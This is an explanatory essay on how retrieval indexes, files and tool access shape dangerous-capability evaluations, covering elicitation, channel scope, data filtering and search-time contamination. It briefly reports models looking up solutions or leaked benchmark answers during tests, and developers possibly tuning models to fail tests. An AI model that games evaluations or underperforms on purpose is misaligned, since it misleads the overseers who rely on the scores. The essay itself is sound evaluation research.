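# Do retrieval indexes, files and tool calls belong inside the scope of dangerous-capability tests?

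## What counts as a channel in a dangerous-capability test?

A dangerous-capability test evaluates whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Typical subjects are cyber attacks and biological weapons. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing groups run these tests, and the results affect whether a company releases a model and with what protections. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the tests' purpose, distinguishes whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm from whether it is inclined to. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

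A channel is any route by which information, or the means to act, reaches a model during a test from outside its weights and the prompt. The weights are the numbers produced by training. The prompt is the text in the model's context, which is the text it has to work from, when the test begins. The software around the model can then add to the context, for example with a passage from a library or the output of a command. A model that fails a question on its own may pass it with a search engine, and the two results support different conclusions about the danger.

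### Ability, refusal and elicitation

A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Refusals come from safeguards, which developers add to keep users from getting harmful help, and refusal tests measure how well those safeguards work. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes these tests from capability tests and recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on or off during a capability test and why. It also distinguishes both from human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with a model's help to what they achieve with, for example, an ordinary internet search.

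*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ability and refusal diverge by scoring twelve commercial models separately on their hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, their resistance to repeated attempts to persuade them to comply, and the usability of the harmful content they produced once they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not produce less usable content when they complied. An AI judge scored resistance and usability, and its scores were roughly 20 points higher than those of three human experts on a 100-point scale, so the models' ranking is more reliable than their absolute scores.

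Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so evaluators often remove them before testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which describes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses and treating the result as a lower bound on what misusers might get out of the model. For the same reason, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run cyber tests with the developers' blocking filters switched off.

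Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do through prompting, fine-tuning (further training), tools, scaffolding or more computation at run time. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, generating several answers and keeping the best, and giving the model access to a command line or the internet. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve a model about as much as using five to twenty times the training computation, so a test without them can badly underestimate what the model can do. Tests can also overestimate a model, and NAAIMES warns that evaluators can overfit by tuning their set-up to the same questions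 they then report on.

A tool can be both a way to elicit a capability and a channel for new information. An evaluator who adds a search tool to bring out a capability also gives the model access to information it may never have had. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says it is unclear how to distinguish an elicitation method that reveals a capability from one through which the model acquires it. People disagree about whether a test should cover the weights alone or the model with its equipment, but both positions require an exact account of that equipment.

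### How outside information gets into the context

A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents from which software fetches passages into the model's context. In a common design, someone splits the documents into passages, and a program turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a query arrives, the program turns it into a vector too, ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the query's (usually using the cosine of the angle between them), and adds the top few to the context next to the question. This lengthens the text the model continues from and leaves its weights unchanged. The query may be the test question itself, which the scaffold sends before the model writes anything, or the model may write its own.

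A mounted filesystem is the files and folders that the test environment lets the model read or write. Inspect, a software package that AISI maintains for running tests, lets an evaluator supply a separate set of files for each test item inside a container, a type of isolated software environment that evaluators call a sandbox. The model runs outside the sandbox. According to AISI, Inspect does too, and it sends commands into the sandbox when the model requests them. A file therefore has no effect until a command opens it and the output enters the model's context. That output need not include the file's text, for instance when a command runs a program stored in the folder and returns only the result.

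A tool call is a model's request that outside software run something, such as a command, a search or another model. According to documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The application that called the model extracts the arguments, runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and includes the result in its next request to the model. The model receives a description of the tool and whatever the application returns, but not the tool's code. It can then make another call based on the result.

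A retrieval index and a filesystem store information, while a tool call lets the model reach that information or anything else the tool can access. An evaluator who records which documents were in the index but not which commands the model could run has described only part of the setup.

Only some channels let the model act as well as read. If the scaffold pastes passages from an index into the context, the model can read them but can't change anything. With a shell, a program that executes typed commands, the model can read, alter and run files and, if there is a network, contact other machines. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog of an open standard for connecting models to tools, describes labels for whether a tool only reads or also modifies its environment, and whether it works in a closed domain or an open world of outside parties. A tool without labels is treated as modifying and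 open. Web search shows why both labels are needed, because it changes nothing in the test environment but the evaluator can't know beforehand what it will return. The labels are only hints, since a tool labeled read-only can still delete files, and the post leaves guarantees to network controls and sandboxing.

### Four facts about any channel

"The model had search" can mean several things, depending on whether the channel was provided, reachable, permitted and used. A channel is provided if the evaluator put it there on purpose, which the configuration shows. It is reachable if an attempt to use it would succeed, and checking this takes an actual attempt because configurations contain mistakes. Whether it is permitted depends on the prompt and on the scope statement, the evaluator's written account of what the model may reach and do in the test. The transcript, which records the model's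 inputs, outputs and tool calls, shows whether the model used the channel. Use can differ from one run to the next while the other three stay fixed.

The following sections use three terms based on the first three facts. An open channel is one that the evaluator provides and the rules permit. A closed channel is one that the set-up makes unreachable; an instruction not to use it does not close it. An undeclared channel is one that the model can reach but that the stated rules do not clearly permit or forbid. These are working definitions, not an official standard. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes close to them in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, where it asks benchmark developers to document both what a model should have available and what rules the prompt should contain. CAISI had encountered an undeclared channel in its own work, when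 its earlier prompts for a set of hacking exercises did not forbid models from looking up solutions online and the models were able to do so.

Three awkward cases show how well the terms hold up.

| Case | Provided | Reachable | Permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty retrieval index | yes | yes | yes | open, but carries nothing |
| Shell without network: local files | yes | yes | yes | open |
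| Shell without network: internet | no | no | makes no difference | closed |
| Web search that is forbidden but works | sometimes | yes | no | none of the three |

An empty retrieval index meets every criterion for an open channel, and a results table could truthfully list "retrieval: yes". But no passage enters the context, so the model scores the same as it would without documents, or slightly worse if it uses its budget on searches that return nothing. The term "used" needs as much care as "open", because the transcript will show queries but no retrieved text.

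The networkless shell is one tool with two channels, one open and one closed. Whether the second channel, the network, is actually closed depends on where the other tools run. Some tools, including web search, run on the model provider's servers, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, and AISI's *Standard Tools* likewise allows for a search provider built into the model. These searches never pass through the sandbox, so cutting off the sandbox's network doesn't block them, and the evaluator has to switch the search tool off separately. An evaluator can also close off a single service instead of the whole network. METR, an independent evaluator, documents a setting in its test software that takes one service, such as the scorer or a hidden set of test questions, off the network so that the model cannot reach it.

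The forbidden web search does not fit the scheme. It works, so it is not closed, and the rules mention it, so it is not undeclared. "Forbidden but reachable" is the best name for it, and the case is common enough to need one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports internet searches for solutions among the common ways in which models went outside the scope or rules of its cyber tests. Evaluators sometimes provide such a search unintentionally, for example by leaving a shell's internet connection on for installing software.

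### Task material, aid or leak

Whether a channel spoils a test depends on the role its information plays, so the four facts do not settle it. One channel can play three roles.

A channel can carry task material or an aid that an attacker would also have, or it can leak the answer. A cyber test that asks for a weakness in a program, for example, has to include the program as task material. As for aids, AISI deliberately left the open internet on in one set of cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. CAISI, reviewing its own logs, counted reading software documentation and consulting reference sheets as legitimate uses of the internet on security exercises.

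The field calls this leak solution contamination. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines it as a model accessing information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. A longer account from CAISI explains that the access is improper when the model solves the task by "accessing information that goes beyond what was intended" and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a bug cannot look up how somebody later fixed the same bug, so a test that lets the model do so no longer measures the ability to fix bugs. Training on the answer is a different problem, because the answer is then in the model's weights and no channel is involved. Contamination during the test can happen even with tasks written after the model's release. It also doesn't require internet access, since a solution file left in the test folder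 is enough.

CAISI's definition has two conditions, and a case can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose a biology item asks why a laboratory method fails. The evaluator meant the model to reason out the answer, but a published paper contains the explanation. Looking up the paper goes beyond what the evaluator intended, but not beyond what a real attacker with a library could do. Under the definition as written, the lookup is contamination if the test imitates someone working without sources, but not if it imitates that attacker. The evaluator therefore has to specify the setting before anyone can tell aids from leaks, which fits NAAIMES's advice to define precisely and in advance what is being measured.

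A channel's role is also independent of whether the model has permission to use it. An answer key in a folder that the model may freely read is a leak, even though reading it breaks no rule. A model that consults a manual on a forbidden website does break a rule, but the manual is only an aid. CAISI's *Background* to the same research judges whether a measurement is valid by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was doing anything wrong.

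### One item, three runs

In a hypothetical test item, the prompt contains a page of notes on a failed culture of baker's yeast, a harmless stand-in for a biological test, and asks which of nine steps caused the failure. Three evaluators each give the item to the same model ten times. The first closes every channel. The second supplies an index of a standard microbiology textbook, and the model writes its own queries. The third supplies the same textbook, but the index also includes, by mistake, a document with the answer key. All three evaluators report eight correct answers out of ten.

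The first score shows that the weights and the prompt are enough for this item, so a person with no books could get the answer from the model. The second score supports a claim about the model together with a textbook. That may be the more relevant claim if the attacker in question owns one, but the second evaluator cannot tell from this run alone how well the model would have done without it. The model might have scored two out of ten without the index, or eight. The third score shows that the model can find a passage and repeat it, but not how much it could have worked out about yeast on its own.

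A reader who sees only "80%" cannot tell which of these claims is meant. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out how the evaluator elicited the capability as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Some of the third evaluator's results may still be usable if the software logged which passages entered the context. If the log shows that the search returned only textbook pages in three of the ten attempts, only those three are the same kind of evidence as the second evaluator's.

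## Should a test measure the weights alone or the model with what it can reach?

The first two yeast evaluators each ran a sound test, but their results could lead to different decisions about the same model. An evaluator who can pay for only one of the two runs has to decide whether to include the textbook. One reason to include it is that weights can't cause harm until somebody runs them, and the people who run models, whether attackers or companies deploying agents, often connect them to other software.

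### The case for counting channels

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety work, defines elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Tools are easy to add, since someone who could never train a model can connect one to a search engine with free software. Shah and colleagues mention a project that improved performance on a set of cyber tests by up to twenty times with tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques.

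METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines set out an early version of this position and recommend giving a model the best available scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, the model should have room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and some way of handling tasks too long for its context. METR's first reason is that people who obtain the weights through a public release, theft or a job at the company can modify the model. Even if the weights stay secure, it is hard to put an upper bound on what users of a widely deployed model might achieve with clever prompting and tools. METR also worries that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying skill. This is harder to hide when the evaluator actively tries to raise the score.

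No evaluator can build every useful tool, so METR suggests doing some basic elicitation and then sorting the failures that remain. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task, such as a tool crash. The evaluator may fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A failure with no obvious remedy during the final test counts against the model. METR treats a browsing tool's failure to read certain websites correctly as a trade-off, because extra code for those sites would help on one task but do little for others. The evaluator may patch the tool on the spot, or try to fix it on practice tasks and accept any failures that remain.

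METR also had to decide how much information an evaluator may give a model. It calls a failure spurious if the model doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, because a standard paragraph in every prompt would fix the problem. It counts a failure as a real limitation if the model lacks a fact that matters only to one task or doesn't understand the technical subject. METR doesn't let evaluators correct real failures in the final test, so they can't type the missing fact into the prompt, but a model that finds the same fact with a browser passes.

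METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them. AISI has since made a shared elicitation checklist for its own teams. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, check that the model uses external tools appropriately, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, ability to judge a model's answers in the subject, and computing power for methods such as running several copies of a model together. It sees some promise in using elicitation for forecasting, because what a model can do today with elaborate help may indicate what later models will do.

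### What each kind of bound requires

The argument so far supports giving the model tools but leaves open which ones. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces a numerical upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The evaluator chooses the measure of harm, builds a safer task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real case. Under this definition, a score for the weights would not be a bound unless the evaluator specified a deployment.

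Redwood Research distinguishes between two purposes of elicitation. One, human-bounding elicitation, puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by scaffolding, fine-tuning or otherwise working with the model. The developer hires a red team to stand in for the adversary, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The team also needs every tool the adversary could get. Contractors working offline can't stand in for terrorists with web access, however skilled they are. This is true even if the developer's product lacks web search, because the adversary can supply his own.

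Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behavior that the tests did not. The test needs the channels that the deployment has, and the attacker's tools are irrelevant. A company that wants to know what its internal coding agent could do to its systems should reproduce the agent's shell and its access to the code. Adding a web search that the agent will never have would measure a different system. The test should, however, include channels that the model is forbidden to use but can still reach, since a misbehaving model may use them anyway.

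One model can therefore need two tests with different tools. For example, if a company hosts a chat model without tools, a test that sets an upper bound on what users could do with its help has to include web search, because users can search the web themselves. A test that bounds what the model could do on its own can leave search out, as long as the company has blocked the model's access to the web.

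### The case for a closed test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at the security firm Pattern Labs (2025), uses a cyber test to illustrate how hard such tests are to design. The evaluator gives a model some code with a security flaw, and the model passes if it uses the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. With search on, the model might find a published account of the flaw, and the test would then measure how well it uses known flaws rather than whether it can discover new ones. With the internet off, the test may be unrealistic, since real attackers are usually online. But using known flaws and discovering new ones are both dangerous abilities, and an evaluator can test them separately, with search on for the first and off for the second.

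A closed test is also easier to repeat. METR's list of things that can go wrong in a task includes software libraries or free services that disappear and websites that block visitors who behave like bots. An online test may also become easier over time because somebody has posted the solution. NAAIMES recommends disabling internet access where it is not essential, so that models can't search for a benchmark's answers. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be both reproducible and valid outside the test. Live search makes it hard to meet both requirements, because it can bring a test closer to real use but makes the results harder to reproduce.

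Some questions are about the weights alone. A developer who removes certain papers from the training data wants to know whether the model lacks the knowledge in them, and an index containing those papers would put it back. (The next section describes such an experiment.) A developer that releases open weights cannot recall them, so it has to ask beforehand what they would add to the models people can already download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, recounts how OpenAI approached this question in August 2025. Its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, and other leading open models did about as well. With scores that close, a better search tool for one model could easily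 have changed their order.

It is tempting to read a closed score as the extra risk that the model brings. Gekker and colleagues define this extra, or marginal, risk as the increase over what other technologies and widely available information already allow. For a person who has the web, it is a difference between two scores:

marginal contribution = score(person + web + model) − score(person + web)

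A closed test measures score(model), the model's score on its own, but the model's contribution is the difference between people's scores with and without it. Suppose novices with the web answer 30 of 100 questions in one subject correctly, and 55 when they also have the model. The model contributes 25 points. In another subject, the same novices might get 60 without the model and 62 with it, so it contributes 2 points. The model's closed score could be 50 in both subjects. Measuring its contribution takes a human uplift study. Zhang cites one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only ordinary internet search.

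The main objection to testing the weights alone is that people seldom use them that way. Anyone who downloads an open model can attach a search tool to it, and many hosted models come with one. Gekker and colleagues point to an earlier set of tests whose designers kept the model offline for safety and acknowledged that this made the tests unlike many realistic attacks.

This reply works against a low score from a test with every channel closed, but it is weak against a high one. A model that does well without tools will probably do at least as well with them, so a high score still matters. A model that does badly offline might do well online, so its low score is poor evidence that a release would be safe. When the channels are open, a low score is reassuring, at least about that set of tools, but it is unclear from a high score, like the second yeast evaluator's, how much the weights contributed.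 So a developer who wants to release a model on the grounds that it lacks a dangerous ability should have to show a low score with tools, and one who claims that filtering the training data removed some knowledge should have to show a low score without them.

### Where does the adding stop?

Once a test includes tools, someone can always propose another tool. An evaluator who adds web search could add a paid database, then specialist software, then a more capable model for the tested model to consult. The more capable model may then be doing the task, and we would learn almost nothing from the score about the model being tested.

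Shah and colleagues accept that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done." They consider a policy of putting in more effort than an attacker would, after allowing for the quality of the effort, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources that could improve safety in other ways. They regard the appropriate amount of elicitation as an open question.

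METR's practical answer is to have evaluators declare only that they know of no easy approach that would predictably improve the model's performance dramatically. METR admits that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works within a week, and it doesn't ask evaluators to rule this out. Ideally, a second team then tests the declaration by trying to beat the score.

In Redwood Research's approach, an evaluator tests the model with the tools that exist now and repeats the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond if a new tool makes it dangerous. It doesn't work for open weights. The people who might improve a released model include the whole research community, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a red team to stand in for them.

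The regress is a real problem, but it is a weak argument for closed tests in particular. An evaluator who gives the model no tools still has to decide how many prompts to try, how many attempts to allow and whether to fine-tune, and doing more of any of these could raise the score. The lack of a natural maximum also doesn't make every stopping point arbitrary. NAAIMES points out that elicitation only needs to reach the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, not the upper limit of the model's ability. The evaluator still needs a rule for when to stop.

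### Three stopping rules

One rule is to test the model with whatever a specified attacker could assemble. Microsoft's framework comes close to this. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Microsoft commits to connecting a model to whichever tools will maximize its performance, and to scaling the effort to the resources of the actors it is worried about. The assessors scored this commitment 75% and wanted more detail about those resources.

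The rule's main weakness is that developers often describe the attacker vaguely or not at all. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published safety policies of this kind by April 2026. Magic, a coding company, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Several others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. An evaluator can't tell from "low-skilled" which tools the attacker would have. Worse, two companies can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

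Zhang proposes that evaluators rate the attacker on six attributes, including technical skill, money and time. On his skill scale, a basic user only writes prompts, and connecting a model to outside tools and data comes two levels higher. His separate infrastructure scale assumes that even the least equipped attacker has access to the public internet. Both ratings seem reasonable, but the skill scale is a poor guide to tool access when a beginner can use a hosted product with built-in search and file handling. Even with a precise description of the attacker, the rule can't be applied when the worry is what the model might do on its own, because there is then no attacker whose tools the evaluator could copy.

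Another rule is to test the model with whatever the deployed product gives it. NAAIMES supports something like this when it recommends that test conditions reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical. The rule is the natural choice for Redwood Research's second kind of bound. But products change. A company can add a search tool months after the test, and the final list of tools may not exist before a release. The rule also assumes that people use the model only through the product, which isn't true of a thief who has the weights or a customer who connects the model to his own software.

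The evaluator could instead give every model the same fixed set of resources, for example one index, one shell and one time limit. Anyone can then repeat the test and compare models, provided the set suits all of them. NAAIMES warns that a prompt that works badly with a particular model reveals little about what that model could do, and the same is true of a scaffold. METR recommends using the best-performing version of the scaffold, which conflicts with a fixed set if different models do best with different scaffolds. A fixed set also has to be updated as attackers abandon old tools, and each update makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

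OpenAI fixed the baseline for comparison, meaning the tools people would have without the model. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary of the company's April 2025 revision, a model reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising each time a new model comes out, but a free model may already give some of the help that counts toward the threshold.

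### Three models under the three rules

Suppose an evaluator has a hundred questions like the one about baker's yeast and three models to test: an open-weight model, a hosted model without search, and a hosted agent with search and files. The attacker is similar to the one that Jin and colleagues assume, a person with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the subject and no laboratory. This person also has a laptop, the public internet and a month. The fixed set consists of a shell without network access and an index of one microbiology textbook. The three rules produce these tests:

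| Model | Named attacker | Deployed product | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | web search, shell, published scaffolds and fine-tuned versions | no channels | shell and textbook |
| Hosted model without search | web pages that the user finds and pastes in | no channels | shell and textbook |
| Hosted agent with search and files | the agent's own tools, plus documents the user uploads | live search and files | shell and textbook |

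The rules differ most for the open-weight model. Its developer ships a file with no tools, so the product rule calls for a closed test, although anyone who downloads the file can add any tools they like. The attacker rule is more realistic. This novice probably can't fine-tune a model, but he can download a version that somebody else fine-tuned and packaged with a search tool. The evaluator therefore has to include other people's published work, and the result needs a date, because that work will improve and the developer can't withdraw the weights. The fixed set is useful for comparing the model with open models already released, and that comparison is a large part of the release decision.

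A hosted model without search can still receive outside information through its user. Jin and colleagues let their attacker add his own text to the model's context over many turns, and a novice with a browser can look up a page on yeast and paste it in. A closed test leaves this out. Giving the model its own search tool is a convenient substitute, but it probably overstates what a novice could do with the model, because the model may write better queries than a novice and recognize the useful page sooner. A study with real novices would be more accurate but would cost much more. The fixed set may also be impractical here, since the evaluator can attach a shell only if the company's interface accepts tool calls.

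With the hosted agent, the attacker rule and the product rule lead to nearly the same test, because the product already contains most of what the novice would want. The fixed set, however, replaces live search with a single textbook, so it probably underestimates an agent whose main strength is finding things online.

A company can turn the hosted model without search into the hosted agent by switching on two tools, without changing the weights. Under the product rule, the earlier test is out of date and the evaluator has to run a new one. Under the attacker rule, the earlier test may still be roughly right about search, because the novice could always look things up. It would be less reliable about the files, since an agent that can save notes and return to them may get through longer tasks than a person pasting in one page at a time.

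## Does a retrieval index reveal a capability or supply it?

A retrieval index reveals a capability if it helps a model apply abilities it already has, and supplies the capability if it contains the answer. The score can be the same in both cases, as in the yeast example. One way to start telling them apart is to control what the model knows before it sees any documents, which requires training it from scratch.

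### Models that never read the relevant papers

Most safeguards for open models suppress knowledge after the model has learned it, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the hazardous material would better resist such training. The researchers trained a group of language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data, with a baseline model learning from the full collection and the others from versions that left out documents related to biological threats.

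The filter used a list of about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model compiled from scientific papers that experts had labeled as relevant to biological threats. The strong filter discarded any training document containing two or more of the terms, which removed about 8% of the main collection. The weak filter did the same for the main collection, but for the last 50 billion tokens, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

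The closed-book test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about harmless biology that stands in for more dangerous knowledge. Guessing at random scores 25%. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also reported scores without the 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a stricter version, the model never saw the options together. The software measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable one.

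| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% |

The filtered models fell to about chance in the strictest version but lost less than two points on a broad test of general knowledge. The filter might also have removed practice questions in the same format, but a lack of knowledge explains the low scores better than a lack of practice. When the researchers trained the baseline and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points.

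The researchers then made an open-book test. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the labeled papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about its own project, describes the filtered model as nearly at chance without the abstracts and close to the unfiltered model with them. A small gap remained, perhaps because a model does best when it can combine knowledge from training with the text it is given. Filtering removed the knowledge but left the model able to use it when someone else provides it.

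### What a low closed-book score is worth

A low closed-book score is the right evidence that filtering worked but, as discussed in the last section, poor evidence that a release would be safe. These models would have failed the open-book test despite passing the closed-book one.

But the open-book test is easier than using a real index. EleutherAI compares it to a perfect retrieval system, because the prompt always contains the right abstract and nothing misleading. With a real index, the model has to write a query and pick the useful passage out of several. A small model that can read an abstract may be bad at both. The open-book score is therefore closer to an upper limit on what an index could add for these models and questions than to an estimate of what one would add.

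Another problem with treating the open-book score as a measure of danger is that a person who has the abstract doesn't need the model, since the researchers asked for questions that a nonexpert would find trivial with the abstract in hand. O'Brien and colleagues argue similarly in a footnote that where a search tool would be enough for the model, people could use the tool themselves, and the model would probably add little. This is convincing for questions about a single fact, but much less so for a task that requires finding thirty papers, noticing where they disagree and working out which one applies. A model that reads well could save a novice a lot of work on such a task, and the experiment doesn't test this.

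The models were also small, had no training in following instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model would probably make better use of the same abstracts. If so, the experiment understates the problem for current systems.

The researchers tried to fix the weakness with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down on harmful subjects. Filtered models with this extra training resisted answering even when given the abstract, but none resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers see a possible advantage for hosted models, because a company could filter the training data and then connect a database of sensitive papers only for users it trusts. Control over access to the index would then be the safeguard, and a test of the weights would reveal little about what a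 trusted user's version could do.

### Later work on filtering

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, and it fell more in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. They also cite two 2026 studies of language models that found filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

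They were less optimistic about how long the protection lasts. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had also expected the computing to be cheap, but they hoped that data would be the obstacle, since the WMDP question sets and papers had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

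So the disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to get the papers, and that matters even more for retrieval, because someone who has the papers can put them in an index without fine-tuning anything. Maiwald and colleagues did not test retrieval, so their result is not evidence for or against the open-book finding. If larger models do lose more knowledge to filtering and also read better, the gap between closed-book and open-book scores should widen as models grow, but this is an untested guess.

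### When the search finds the test itself

O'Brien and colleagues put the answer in the prompt on purpose, but an evaluator who allows live web search can do it by accident. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a search returns a copy of the test. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three public benchmarks and checked whether the agents' sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models.

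They found such copies, with the correct answers, for about 3% of questions. The rate was about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), about 1% on SimpleQA (questions asking for short facts), and between 2% and 4% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In some logs, an agent worked out its own answer, then adopted a different one it found in the dataset.

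On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents did much better on the questions where they had found a copy than on the rest. Those questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This comparison is convincing because only access to Hugging Face changed.

If the 15% means percentage points, losing 15 points on 3% of the questions lowers a benchmark's total score by only about half a point. That could change the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard, but it would rarely change the conclusion about whether a model has a dangerous ability. Han and colleagues put more weight on trust in the results than on the size of the effect.

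Half a point may be too low an estimate, since Hugging Face is only one site. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark came out. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that the agents had been getting help from later pages, such as copies of questions or discussions of them. This is weaker evidence than the result from blocking Hugging Face, because the date filter relied on incomplete information about when pages appeared. Turning search off had a far larger effect and cut one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam to about a third. But that drop also includes the loss of what the agent had learned from legitimate sources, so it can't all be counted as contamination.

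The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Switching search providers may therefore change the amount of leakage even if the model and questions stay the same.

### How much of a leak does a model need?

A page can reveal that a benchmark exists without revealing any answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a study from June 2026, distinguish three levels of leakage:

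- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that host exam questions. The agent has not opened the pages yet.
- **Question-context leakage:** a page contains the wording of the question or its source passage, but no answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** a page contains both the question and its correct answer.

They looked for metadata leaks by matching web addresses against known patterns, and for question leaks by measuring how much text the page shared with the question. They used another language model to judge whether the page leaked the answer. When people checked the answer leaks the model flagged on one benchmark, about 95% were real.

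Most of the experiments ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that keeps a full record of its searches, on six sets of medical questions. Leakage varied widely across the sets. The agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams and has many copies online, but to about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer set.

Only explicit answers helped reliably. When the agent found one on MedMCQA, it got the question right about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the whole set. Finding only the question did not consistently help, and on MedMCQA the agent got just 62% of those questions right, perhaps because they were harder or because it wasted effort on pages that looked promising. Scores were higher with metadata leaks on four benchmarks and lower on two. A count of suspicious web addresses, roughly what Han and colleagues used,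 is therefore a poor measure of how much a model benefited.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions without a metadata leak (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149. Leaving out those three gives a score of 23.3%, so leaked answers explain about 1.5 points of the difference. The rest may be because the 77 questions were harder. On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives a negative number, because the agent did better on questions without a metadata leak. I read the 4% as a rough upper estimate for these benchmarks, not as the amount by which leaked answers raised the score.

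The commercial agents show that the number of leaks doesn't measure how much they raise the score. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60. It scored 97% without search, which left little for the leaks to add, and 99% with it. An evaluator who looked only at the log would have discarded those 60 results, but one who also tested the model without search would know that it could have answered most of those questions anyway.

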